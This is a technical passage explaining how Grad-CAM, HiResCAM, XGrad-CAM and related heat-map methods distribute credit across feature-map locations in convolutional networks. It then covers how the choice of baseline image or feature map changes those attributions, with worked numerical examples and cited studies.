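In Hamilton and colleagues' heat maps for this function, Grad-CAM extends the positive contributions from the right side into the left. Integrated Gradients on the feature map and a sampling estimate of the Shapley values both assign no contribution to the left half.

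### When averaging is harmless

Averaging the gradient over locations changes nothing if each channel's gradient is the same at every location. This is the condition in Hamilton and colleagues' Proposition 4.2, and ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets meet it at the layer that feeds their pooled linear head.

Users can easily choose the wrong layer, though. Cai points out that a normalisation step and a ReLU typically come between the last convolution and the pooling. If a user selects the raw output of the convolution, the gradients are no longer equal across locations, because the gradient is zero wherever the input to the ReLU is negative.

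For example, suppose one channel has raw outputs (2, −4), and the head applies a ReLU, averages the two locations and multiplies by −2. The score is −2. The gradients are −1 at location 1 and 0 at location 2, so the pooled gradient is −0.5 and the Grad-CAM map is (−1, 2). After the final ReLU, only location 2 is bright, although its raw output has no effect on the score. The activation-times-gradient map is (−2, 0), which is correct. Taking the feature map after the network's own ReLU avoids the problem. The activations are then (2, 0), both gradients are −1, and both methods give (−2, 0).

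Averaging also does no harm at locations where every channel's activation is zero, because both maps are zero there. The risk is greatest where the channels respond strongly but the head gives that response little or no weight.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed the activation-times-gradient map as a replacement for Grad-CAM. They called it HiResCAM, for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, although its grid has no more locations than Grad-CAM's. With the usual ReLU, the formula is

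L(h,w) = ReLU(Σ_c g(c,h,w) · A(c,h,w))

HiResCAM needs the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM, so the only change in the code is to leave out the averaging.

Draelos and Carin object that a single weight can only scale a channel's activations or reverse all their signs. If the gradient is positive at one location and negative at another, a single weight cannot represent both.

They prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The logit of such a network is

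f(A) = Σ_(h,w) Σ_c u(c,h,w) · A(c,h,w) + bias

where u(c,h,w) is a separate learned weight for every channel and location. The gradient is simply u(c,h,w), so the HiResCAM total at each location, before the ReLU, is exactly what that location adds to the logit. The totals add up to the logit minus the bias, which is f(A) − f(0). As with the pooled linear head, these totals are also the Shapley values for a zero background.

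Grad-CAM replaces the weights u(c,h,w) with their mean over locations, which can erase credit as well as spread it. For example, suppose a single channel has activations (3, 1) and weights (2, −2) at two locations, with no bias. The logit is 6 − 2 = 4, and the HiResCAM totals are (6, −2). The mean weight is zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

The proof covers only this kind of head, with HiResCAM applied at the last convolutional layer. It includes the pooled linear head as a special case but not VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee for other heads or for earlier layers.

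Part of the guarantee carries over, since the activation-times-gradient map satisfies the dummy axiom for any head. But a zero in the map does not prove that a location is irrelevant. With the head min(A1, 1) and A1 = 3, the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. HiResCAM therefore assigns location 1 a value of 0, even though setting A1 to 0 would reduce the score to 0.

Because the methods agree on networks with a pooled linear head, Draelos and Carin compared the maps on real images using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 that they modified to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They fine-tuned both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes. They then computed, on 1,449 validation images, the distance between each map and the true contributions of the locations.

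HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, and had to be, because its map is provably identical to the true contributions. Grad-CAM's mean distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet variant, so the two methods differ on trained networks and not only in constructed examples. We can infer little from these distances about how misleading a map would look to a person.

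Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans in which a network detected two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are selected examples, and Draelos and Carin argue that a network may rely on the wrong part of an image. A map's medical plausibility is therefore not evidence that it is faithful, and the comparison is evidence of faithfulness only as far as the proof covers that network.

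### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Draelos and Carin say that only a proof can establish whether a map is faithful, because nobody knows in advance which locations a trained network uses. One way around this is to build a network that cannot use part of the image, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They then measured how much credit different methods gave to that part.

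They removed VGG-16's last pooling step, which left a final feature map with 256 channels and 14 × 14 locations. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all weights for the lower nine rows of locations at zero, so only the upper five rows could affect the score.

Each location responds to a large patch of the image, so some pixels in the area covered by the lower nine rows still influence the upper five. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these patches back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows had no influence. They call this strip, 24% of the image, the dead zone.

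When the network was trained on ImageNet with the weights held at zero, its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. The researchers attribute the small loss to objects in ImageNet usually being near the centre.

Their theorem concerns a simpler, untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. They draw the filter values and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at location (i,j) is at least

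((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

In this formula, h × w is the size of the feature map and h′ × w′ is its size after max pooling. The vector m contains the pixels under the filter at that location, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, regardless of whether the location lies in the half that the linear layer uses. Before training, Grad-CAM's expected brightness at a location therefore depends on the image content there and not on whether the head uses it.

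The final ReLU accounts for part of this result. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive and are independent of the activations, so each total averages to zero before the ReLU. The ReLU sets the negative totals to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem shows that unused locations often light up by chance in an untrained network. It does not imply that a trained network will favour them, so the experiments were necessary.

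Taimeskhanov and colleagues built two sets of 100 images, with one image for each of 100 animal classes.

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same class.
- STACK-GEN contains generated pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind, cropped so that the lower animal lies mostly in the dead zone.

For each heat map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the values in the dead zone by the norm of the whole map. The table shows the mean ratio multiplied by 100. A uniformly bright map would score about 49, because the square root of 54/224 is 0.49.

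| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All the methods except HiResCAM give each channel one weight for the entire grid, but they choose that weight differently. For example, Score-CAM masks the image with each channel and bases the weight on the resulting score, while Opti-CAM searches for the weights that make the masked image score highest. Score-CAM uses no gradients, yet it still highlighted the dead zone, so the problem isn't limited to gradient averaging and can arise with any single weight per channel.

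A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a channel that responds to an animal's head in the upper part of the image also responds to one in the dead zone. The classifier head uses only the upper response, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over locations to give the channel a single weight, so the heat map highlights both.

A map with exactly Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 has about 5% of its squared brightness in the dead zone, not almost a quarter, because the measure takes a square root. The images were also a severe test, since each had a second animal of the same class where the network could not use it. An ordinary photograph would probably have weaker activations at the bottom edge. However, the measure counts only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, and the head gives no weight to nine of the 14 rows of locations. Grad-CAM's figure over all the unused locations could only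 be the same or higher.

HiResCAM's score of zero follows from the construction. Zero weights in the first fully connected layer make the gradient zero, even though this network has several such layers and so falls outside Draelos and Carin's proof. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found that HiResCAM's enlarged map is blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% has no influence. Pixels in the strip between can affect the score through the upper five rows of locations, yet receive no credit. HiResCAM correctly identifies the locations the head uses, but enlarging the grid does not show which pixels influenced those locations.

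### Credit for channels and credit for locations

Some methods keep a single weight per channel but derive it from axioms. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) asked why Grad-CAM should use the plain mean of the gradients and proposed XGrad-CAM, which derives its weights from two axioms. Let β(c) be the weight of channel c, so the map is Σ_c β(c) · A(c,h,w).

- Conservation: the map, summed over all locations, equals the score f(A).
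- Sensitivity: for each channel, the sum of β(c) · A(c,h,w) over locations equals the fall in the score when zeros replace that channel.

No choice of weights satisfies both exactly for every network. Fu and colleagues therefore look for weights that keep the total violation small. They use a property of networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. Such a network is linear in small regions, so its score at A is

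f(A) = Σ_c Σ_(h,w) g(c,h,w) · A(c,h,w) + ε

where ε collects the effect of the biases in the later layers. Substituting this into the conservation requirement leaves a difference between g · A and β · A for each channel, plus ε. The sensitivity requirement gives the same difference for each channel separately, plus another remainder that depends on how the gradients change when the channel disappears.

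Fu and colleagues computed both remainders for 1,000 images at the last spatial layers of five networks. They found them small on average and dropped them. Since ε can be positive or negative, a small average does not by itself rule out large values for individual images. Without the remainders, both requirements hold if

β(c) · Σ_(h,w) A(c,h,w) = Σ_(h,w) g(c,h,w) · A(c,h,w)

for every channel. Dividing by the channel's total activation gives

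β(c) = Σ_(h,w) [A(c,h,w) / Σ_(i,j) A(c,i,j)] · g(c,h,w)

where i and j also run over all locations. This is a weighted average of the gradients, in which a location counts in proportion to its activation. Grad-CAM gives every location equal weight. On the pooled linear head, the gradients are equal and both averages give the same result, so XGrad-CAM also reduces to CAM there.

In the two-location example, the total activation is 3.5, so

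β = (0.5/3.5) · 1 + (3/3.5) · 0 = 1/7 ≈ 0.143

Multiplying the activations by this weight gives the map (0.071, 0.429). Its values add up to the score, 0.5, so conservation holds. Removing the only channel lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, so sensitivity also holds. However, location 2 receives six times as much credit as location 1.

XGrad-CAM corrects the size of each channel's contribution but not its position. The equation for β(c) makes each channel's total equal to its total in the activation-times-gradient map. XGrad-CAM then distributes that total over the locations in proportion to their activations, which neither axiom justifies. If the players are channels, the example has only one player, which correctly receives all 0.5 units of credit. That game does not divide the credit among locations, although a heat map is supposed to show which location produced it.

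The results of the dead-zone experiment are consistent with this analysis. XGrad-CAM scored 23.8 and 22.8, about the same as Grad-CAM, so the improved weights did not reduce the credit for unused locations.

Ablation-CAM also treats channels as the players. It sets one channel at a time to zero and measures how far the score falls. Fu and colleagues divide this fall by the channel's total activation to get the weight, which makes sensitivity hold exactly. In the example, the weight is 0.5/3.5, and the map is the same as XGrad-CAM's. The original version divides roughly by the score, so the weight is 1 and the map is (0.5, 3). The choice of divisor changes the map's brightness but not the 6 to 1 ratio between its two values.

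Exact sensitivity doesn't guarantee conservation either. If the head outputs the smaller of two channels' activations at a single location, and both are 1, removing either channel lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each channel receives a credit of 1, so the map adds up to 2 even though the score is 1. Ablation-CAM also needs a separate forward pass for every channel, usually hundreds per image.

Cai's ShapleyCAM starts with locations as players but averages afterwards. It extends the linear approximation behind the activation-times-gradient map to second order, so that it includes the curvature of the head. The Shapley values of the approximate game use the weights

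W(c,h,w) = g(c,h,w) − ½ · (H·A)(c,h,w)

where H, the Hessian matrix, records how each gradient changes when any activation changes. The variant called ShapleyCAM-H multiplies each activation by its own weight, as HiResCAM does. ShapleyCAM itself averages W over locations first, as Grad-CAM does. Cai applies both to a modified output score, but the effect of the averaging is the same for a logit.

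Suppose a head squares the activation at location 1 and does not use location 2. With A = (2, 3), the score is 4. At location 1, the gradient is 4 and the curvature term subtracts 2, leaving a weight of 2. At location 2, both terms are zero. ShapleyCAM-H therefore gives (4, 0), which correctly assigns the whole score to location 1, whereas HiResCAM gives (8, 0). ShapleyCAM averages the weights 2 and 0 to get 1, so its map is (2, 3), which is brighter at the unused location despite the improved approximation.

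The table applies all these methods to the original example, f(A) = min(A1, 1) with A = (0.5, 3). ShapleyCAM matches Grad-CAM there because the head has no curvature at that point.

| Method | Location 1 (used) | Location 2 (unused) | Sum (score is 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.071 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
| Ablation-CAM, divided by total activation | 0.071 | 0.429 | 0.5 |
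| ShapleyCAM | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| ShapleyCAM-H | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### The case for averaging

Cai gives a reason to average the gradient even though doing so loses the game-theoretic properties. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while activations preserve the spatial structure of the image and may be more reliable. Using a single weight per channel preserves more of that structure.

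This argument holds if a channel's true gradient is the same at all 196 locations of a 14 × 14 grid and each measured gradient contains independent noise. Averaging then reduces the noise by a factor of 14. But if the true gradients differ, the mean is wrong at most locations even without noise. In the network with the dead zone, the gradients in the lower nine rows were exactly zero, with no noise to remove, so averaging could only add error there.

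Localisation results give better evidence for averaging. Draelos and Carin compared each map with the object outlines that annotators drew. They measured intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. For each method, class and network, they used the brightness threshold that gave the best result. On the ResNet variant, the mean score was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant, the means were 29.4% and 28.9%.

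The advantage is modest and varies by class. On the DenseNet variant, HiResCAM did better for nine of the 20 classes, including airplanes and birds. Grad-CAM's largest lead on the ResNet variant was for sofas, at 36.3% against 28.3%.

Draelos and Carin also asked 42 online workers to compare pairs of maps from the ResNet variant without telling them which method had produced which. Five workers judged each of 250 pairs for size, smoothness and focus on the object. The workers more often chose Grad-CAM's map as smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, as bigger in 16 and as more focused in 18.

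A classifier often relies on a small distinctive part of an object, so a map that spreads beyond that part can cover the object better. This is useful for outlining objects with a network trained only on image labels, but it does not make the map a better explanation. Draelos and Carin argue that if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct explanation should highlight the tracks, and its overlap with the train will be low. The workers' judgements of focus have the same limitation, because the workers could see the object but not what the network had used.

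Tests that alter the image seem more relevant, since they measure how the network responds. Cai multiplied each image by its heat map, which kept mainly the areas where the map was bright, and measured the average fall in the predicted class's probability. A small fall suggests that the map retained the important parts. Cai also dimmed those areas instead, and in that test a large fall is better. The table shows the results for three of the networks, with each map's overall brightness for comparison.

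| Network | Method | Overall brightness | Fall with bright areas kept (lower is better) | Fall with bright areas dimmed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 30.06 | 22.67 | 38.68 |
| VGG-16 | HiResCAM | 27.90 | 25.07 | 35.66 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 36.36 | 16.91 | 38.37 |
| ResNet-50 | HiResCAM | 35.21 | 18.00 | 37.35 |
| MobileNet-V2 | Grad-CAM | 42.15 | 16.97 | 51.55 |
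| MobileNet-V2 | HiResCAM | 44.19 | 15.90 | 55.59 |

For ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2, these maps come from the raw output of the last convolution, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ. Grad-CAM did better on both tests for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and HiResCAM did better on both for MobileNet-V2. In each case, the method with the brighter map did better. In Cai's results for ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM likewise had brighter maps and did better.

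Both tests directly reward brightness, because a brighter map leaves more of the image in place when used as the mask and removes more when the mask is reversed. Cai warns that a useless map that is bright at nearly every pixel can score almost perfectly on the first test. Grad-CAM may therefore score better because it highlights larger areas, rather than because it chooses locations more accurately. A fairer comparison would first adjust the maps to cover the same amount of the image.

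## What the choice of background signal changes

Most examples so far have used a zero background, so the difference A − b was the activation A. With any other background, a location receives credit for how its activation differs from the background signal that would replace it. The map can then change shape or turn negative, even though the image, network and class stay the same.

### Credit as a difference from the background

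The effect is easiest to see in image search, where Hamilton and colleagues derive the Shapley values exactly. Their Proposition 4.1 covers a network that pools the feature maps of two images, multiplies the two means of each channel and adds up the products. Let q(c) be the mean of channel c for the query, which is the image the user searches with, and let A be the feature map of a search result. The similarity is

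f(A) = Σ_c q(c) · (1/N) · Σ_(h,w) A(c,h,w)

For a fixed query, this is the pooled linear head with q(c) in place of the learned weight u(c), so the Shapley value has the same form as before:

credit(h,w) = (1/N) · Σ_c q(c) · (A(c,h,w) − b(c,h,w))

Hamilton and colleagues call this heat map a Search Activation Map. They added the background term to an earlier adaptation of CAM to similarity models, and the map has the same form as that adaptation when b = 0.

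The formula amounts to computing one zero-background map for the result and another for the background, then subtracting the second from the first at each location. A background with the same activations everywhere shifts all locations by the same amount. This preserves their order of brightness but changes which ones fall below zero and disappear in the final ReLU. A background that varies by location also changes the pattern.

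Hamilton and colleagues use a background signal to explain why one search result ranked above another. The query shows a guitar player, the best result shows another guitar player, and the second-best result shows a guitar. With no background, the map for the best result highlights the guitar. With the second-best result as the background, the map highlights the player instead of the guitar, because both results contain one.

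Suppose, for example, that channel 1 responds to guitars and channel 2 to people, and that the query is q = (2, 1). The best result has activations (4, 0) at location 1 and (0, 3) at location 2, so its similarity is 5.5. The second-best result contains only a guitar and has a similarity of 4.

| Background | Credit of location 1 (guitar) | Credit of location 2 (player) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
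| Second-best result, guitar at location 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second-best result, guitar at location 2 | 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

With either version of the second-best result as background, the credits add up to 1.5, the gap between the two similarities. But the credit moves to the player only if the two guitars are in the same place, because the subtraction compares matching grid positions and a shared object cancels only where it overlaps. Hamilton and colleagues illustrate the effect with a single example, which doesn't show how often real search results line up this well.

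### A background that reverses the sign

The background can also turn a positive credit into a negative one. In the earlier example with the head min(A1, 1) and activations (0.5, 3), location 2 has zero credit whatever the background. For b1 ≤ 1, location 1 has credit 0.5 − b1, which is negative when b1 is greater than 0.5.

| b1 | Score of the background | Credit of location 1 | After the final ReLU |
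|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 |

The value of −0.3 is correct, because the image has a weaker signal at location 1 than the background does and so scores 0.3 lower than the background. The final ReLU sets this value to zero and leaves a blank map, even though location 1 is the only location that the head uses. With a non-zero background, the correct map often includes negative credits, and a display needs a separate colour for them.

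Averaging the gradient makes the problem worse. If the background is 0.8 at both locations, replacing A with A − b in Grad-CAM's formula gives 0.5 · (−0.3) = −0.15 at location 1 and 0.5 · 2.2 = 1.1 at location 2, so only location 2, the unused one, is bright after the ReLU.

A new background changes both factors in the Integrated Gradients formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) calls the delta and the cumulated gradients. Methods such as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM compute the gradient only at A, so a new background changes only the difference A − b and requires no extra backward pass.

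### When zero means absence

People usually apply Grad-CAM after a ReLU, where zero has a fairly natural meaning. It is the lowest possible activation, and it means that the filter's weighted sum did not exceed zero, so the pattern was missing or too weak. Before the ReLU, zero has no such meaning, because a raw output of −4 is further from a detection than an output of 0. Many networks also subtract each channel's average over the training images before the ReLU, so a value near zero there can be an ordinary response.

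Even after a ReLU, an activation of zero can help explain the score, but it gets credit only if the background value is nonzero. Suppose the score for "horse" falls when channel 1 detects stripes, with f(A) = 1 − A1, and the image has no stripes, so A1 = 0. The lack of stripes is a reason for the high score. With a zero background, its credit is (0 − 0) · (−1) = 0. With a background that contains stripes, such as b1 = 0.8, its credit is (0 − 0.8) · (−1) = 0.8.

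*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of this problem. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would assign it no importance. The problem is general because, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out, the baseline has to be a possible input value, so a real measurement can have the same value as the placeholder for a missing one.

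Whether zero is a suitable background also depends on the head. Suppose that multiplying every activation by a positive number t multiplies the score by t^k, for some fixed power k. A theorem of Euler's then gives

Σ_c Σ_(h,w) A(c,h,w) · ∂f/∂A(c,h,w) = k · f(A)

The activation-times-gradient map therefore sums to k times the score. The cubic head in the earlier example has k = 3, so its map summed to 648 when the score was 216.

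Zero is a convenient background for a head built only from linear layers without biases, ReLUs and pooling. Such a head has k = 1, its score for a zero feature map is zero, and its heat map adds up to the score. The gradients also stay the same along the straight path from zero to A, so a single gradient gives the same credits as Integrated Gradients.

This convenience disappears when the head has biases. The credits of a linear head leave out its bias, as in the HiResCAM proof. In a head with several layers, biases also affect which ReLUs are active, so the gradients can change along the path. Normalisation with fixed averages has the same effect, because it adds constants. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* notes that networks with biases often still output values near zero when the input is zero, and calls the zero baseline "reasonable,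 although arbitrary".

A zero background signal fails outright for a scale-invariant head, whose score stays the same when all activations are scaled by the same factor. Such a head has k = 0, so its activation-times-gradient map always sums to zero. Hamilton and colleagues used one such head, cosine similarity, in their experiments.

Suppose a search result has pooled features (3, 4) and the query has (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. Its gradient with respect to the result's pooled features is (0.128, −0.096), and multiplying each component by its feature gives 0.384 and −0.384. If location 1 has activations (6, 0) and location 2 has (0, 8), the channel means are 3 and 4, and the two locations receive these same values as credits. Grad-CAM gives the same values because each channel's gradient is equal at both locations.

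The credits add up to zero although the similarity is 0.6. Shrinking all the activations together never lowers the similarity, which is undefined when they are all zero. Integrating from zero does not help. With the sampling rule described earlier, the estimate for location 1 is 0.384 with one sample, 1.12 with 10 and 1.99 with 100. It grows without limit as the number of samples increases, while the estimate for location 2 falls equally fast.

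A background that points in another direction solves the problem. For example, a background with activations (0, 0) at location 1 and (0, 10) at location 2 has pooled features (0, 5) and a similarity of 0 to the query. The single gradient at A now gives 0.384 for location 1 and (8 − 10) · (−0.048) = 0.096 for location 2. The sum is 0.48, reasonably close to the true difference of 0.6. Location 2's contribution is now positive because A has less of the mismatching channel there than the background does.

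For cosine similarity, to which Proposition 4.1 does not apply, Hamilton and colleagues estimate the Shapley values by sampling masks. They fill the masked locations with the features of a blurred copy of the image, which avoids zero vectors, for which cosine similarity is undefined.

Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, causes a similar problem at every location. It subtracts the mean across the channels of a patch vector and divides by their spread, so scaling the vector has almost no effect. If the head starts with layer normalisation and no connection bypasses it, the activation-times-gradient map is essentially blank. Grad-CAM's map usually isn't blank, but nearly all its credit comes from multiplying a location's activations by gradients from other locations.

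### Backgrounds set in the image or in the feature map

Grad-CAM implicitly sets the background b to zero in the feature map A itself. A user can instead choose a background image, run it through the layers before A and use the resulting feature map as b, which takes one extra forward pass.

*Best of both worlds* (2021) lists several such images for explanations at hidden layers, including a black image, a white image, noise, and the pixel-wise average or median of many images. It mostly reports results for the white image. It also describes a background that the user finds directly in the hidden layer, by searching for activations close to A that make the network's output as uncertain as possible. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and would make the output more certain.)

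A zero feature map and a black image can give credits of opposite sign when used as the background signal. Suppose a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels in a patch, adds a bias of 0.8 and applies a ReLU. A black patch has pixel values of zero, so its activation is 0.8. If the activation at location 1 of the actual image is 0.5, the credit under the head min(A1, 1) is 0.5 with a zero feature map. With a black image, the credit is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, because the actual image activates the filter less than a black patch does.

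A black image does not generally produce a zero feature map in deeper layers or a neutral output. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave a black image to VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. The network assigned a probability of 0.076 to "matchstick" and 0.057 to "nematode", whereas an even spread over its 1,000 classes would give each 0.001.

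Preprocessing can cause further confusion because many classifiers subtract the average colour of the training images from their input. For these networks, an array of zeros represents a grey image, and a black image consists of negative numbers.

There may be no image that produces a zero feature map. Suppose two filters have opposite weights and a bias of 0.5 each. If the first filter's weighted sum for a patch is s, the raw outputs are s + 0.5 and −s + 0.5. These add up to 1, so at least one is positive for any patch. If both biases are −0.5 instead, every patch with s between −0.5 and 0.5 gives zero in both channels, so many different images produce a zero feature map.

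If b is computed from a background image, the network can produce b, but not necessarily the mixtures of b and the actual image's feature map. When half of the locations are masked, the head receives features of the actual image next to features of the background image. Neighbouring locations are computed from overlapping image patches, so there may be no single image that produces both sets of features. The same applies when the two feature maps are blended at every location.

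### Should the background have a near-zero score?

In the preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) regard the lack of a clear and unique background image as a basic flaw in gradient-based maps. They argue that without one, nobody can say what difference in the input the map explains. Their main target is ODAM, a relative of HiResCAM for object detectors, which multiplies activations by gradients and so implicitly uses a zero feature map as its background. The objection applies equally to Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

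Their remedy is to determine the baseline from an input image alone. The user chooses the image, black by default, and runs it through the whole network. Its feature map becomes b, and the network's output for it becomes the output baseline, whatever the value. The credits then account for the difference f(A) − f(b).

This contradicts the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to check that the baseline has a near-zero score. They reasoned that people assign blame by imagining that a cause is absent, so the baseline should be an input with a neutral prediction. A near-zero score also makes the credits easier to read, because they then add up to approximately the output and the reader can ignore the baseline.

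Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the baseline not only to have a low score but also to convey "a complete absence of signal", which in their view both a black image and noise do. A low score was not enough for them because someone could alter a picture of a microscope slightly, in a carefully designed way, so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Used as a baseline, that picture could leave traces of the microscope in the explanation.

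Cui and Fan call the near-zero rule mistaken. Their main example is DETR, an object detector that outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. The natural zero points would be a black image, a class probability of zero and the origin of the coordinate system. But a black image does not produce the other two, because DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for it. They argue that it is almost impossible to start from the desired output and find an image that produces it. They think the rule seemed to work for classifiers only because softmax pushes most class probabilities close to zero.

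Completeness holds for any background, so a non-zero background score does not make the credits wrong. If an image has a score of 10 and the background has a score of 7, the credits add up to the difference of 3. Requiring the background to give a near-zero output would make little sense for box coordinates, where zero is just the edge of the picture.

For classifiers, "mistaken" is still too strong a word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the rule because it makes credits easier to interpret, and it does. In the example with scores of 10 and 7, a reader who forgets the background would think the map explains all 10 units, when it explains only the 3-unit difference.

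It is also debatable whether the baseline must correspond to an actual input. For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word with a vector of zeros, although no word has that vector. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. One could defend a zero feature map in a similar way if the head treats weak activations as unimportant, but this defence fails for cosine similarity.

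The rule that a baseline's output should be near zero needs restating for Grad-CAM. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote it for outputs between 0 and 1, such as probabilities, but Grad-CAM differentiates a logit. A logit of zero is not neutral in itself, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neutral baseline is better defined as one that gives every class the same probability.

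### Black, blurred, random and reference backgrounds

In practice, the choice of background depends on which comparison the user wants to make.

| Background | What a location's credit measures |
|---|---|
| Zero feature map | The effect of its activations compared with none |
| Black image | The effect of its content compared with darkness |
| Blurred copy of the image | The effect of its fine detail |
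| Random noise | The effect of its content compared with meaningless texture |
| Image with near-uniform class probabilities | The effect of its content compared with an undecided classifier |
| Another image, or the average of another class | The effect of its difference from that alternative |

For Integrated Gradients on pixels, a black baseline works badly with dark objects, because black pixels match it and receive no credit. In one example from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the animal. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin cancer, because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma and the lesion would receive no credit. These examples weaken Cui and Fan's claim that black is the natural reference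 for both people and models.

A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with objects of that colour. A method that works on a late feature map should be less affected, because each activation depends on a large patch of the image. The edge of a black object produces activations that differ from those of an all-black image, so at least the outline can receive credit.

A blurred copy of the image keeps the overall colours and removes the detail. Sarpong and Commey illustrate one advantage with a diagram in which the path from a blurred baseline stays among realistic inputs, while the path from zero starts outside them. However, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change when blurred, so they may receive little credit. For example, if a classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by the blue sky, the heat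 map may miss the sky's contribution because the sky looks much the same in the blurred copy.

Random noise has no preferred colour, but some of its pixels match the image by chance, and the image loses credit at those points, which leaves speckles in the map. Averaging over many noise images reduces this. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) argues that uniform noise is also unlike anything the network saw in training and is no more meaningful than zero. With noise centred on the image itself, another common choice, the map shows the effect of small disturbances rather than of removing the content.

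Choosing the image whose pixels are as far as possible from the original avoids matching colours. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tried this and pointed out that such an image contains a lot of information about the original, so it does not represent absence. The article found no single best baseline. Tests that remove pixels cannot easily show which baseline is best either, because they also have to replace the removed pixels with something, and the blurred baseline did particularly well when the test itself used blurring.

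Lerma and Lucas adjust the black image until the classifier has almost no preference. They start from black pixels and minimise

λ · (deviation of the output from equal probabilities) + (1 − λ) · (deviation of the image from black)

with λ = 0.9. The best results came from measuring the output's deviation by its largest error for any class. The resulting pixel values lay between −5.0 and 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 255, so the image still looked black, though some values were slightly outside the valid range. The class probabilities now ranged from 0.0001 to 0.0036. The highest was therefore 3.6 times the ideal value of 0.001, compared with 76 times before.

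This shows that searching for an input that produces a chosen output can work approximately for a classifier, although Cui and Fan considered this almost impossible for deep networks in general. Like the procedure in the warning about the microscope, however, the search uses a small, carefully designed change to force a particular output. Starting from black leaves less content that could show up in the explanation. The practical benefit was small. Lerma and Lucas show heat maps for one photograph of "picks" (guitar picks or similar objects) and describe the differences as minimal.

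Another image or class is the right background for a contrastive question, such as why a network chose "wolf" instead of "husky". The guitar example is also contrastive. For a pooled linear head, a user could set b to the average activations of husky pictures, and each location would get credit for how much it raises the wolf score above an average husky's.

In 2025, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, used reference images in a different way. They pool the feature map of the image into a vector z and do the same for a group of reference images, whose mean is μ. The channel weights are

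w = S⁻¹ · (z − μ)

where the matrix S records how the reference images vary around their mean. If the channels vary independently, a channel receives a large weight when the image differs strongly from the references and the references differ little from one another. The heat map is Σ_c w(c) · A(c,h,w). The calculation uses neither gradients nor class scores, so it also works for networks without a classifier.

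The choice of reference images changes what the heat map explains. Li and colleagues use images from other classes to show why an image belongs to its class, and images from one particular class to show why it does not belong to that class. When a handwritten 9 is compared with zeros, the map highlights the bottom of the 9. When zeros that the network misread are compared with ordinary zeros, the map highlights gaps in the loop and extra strokes.

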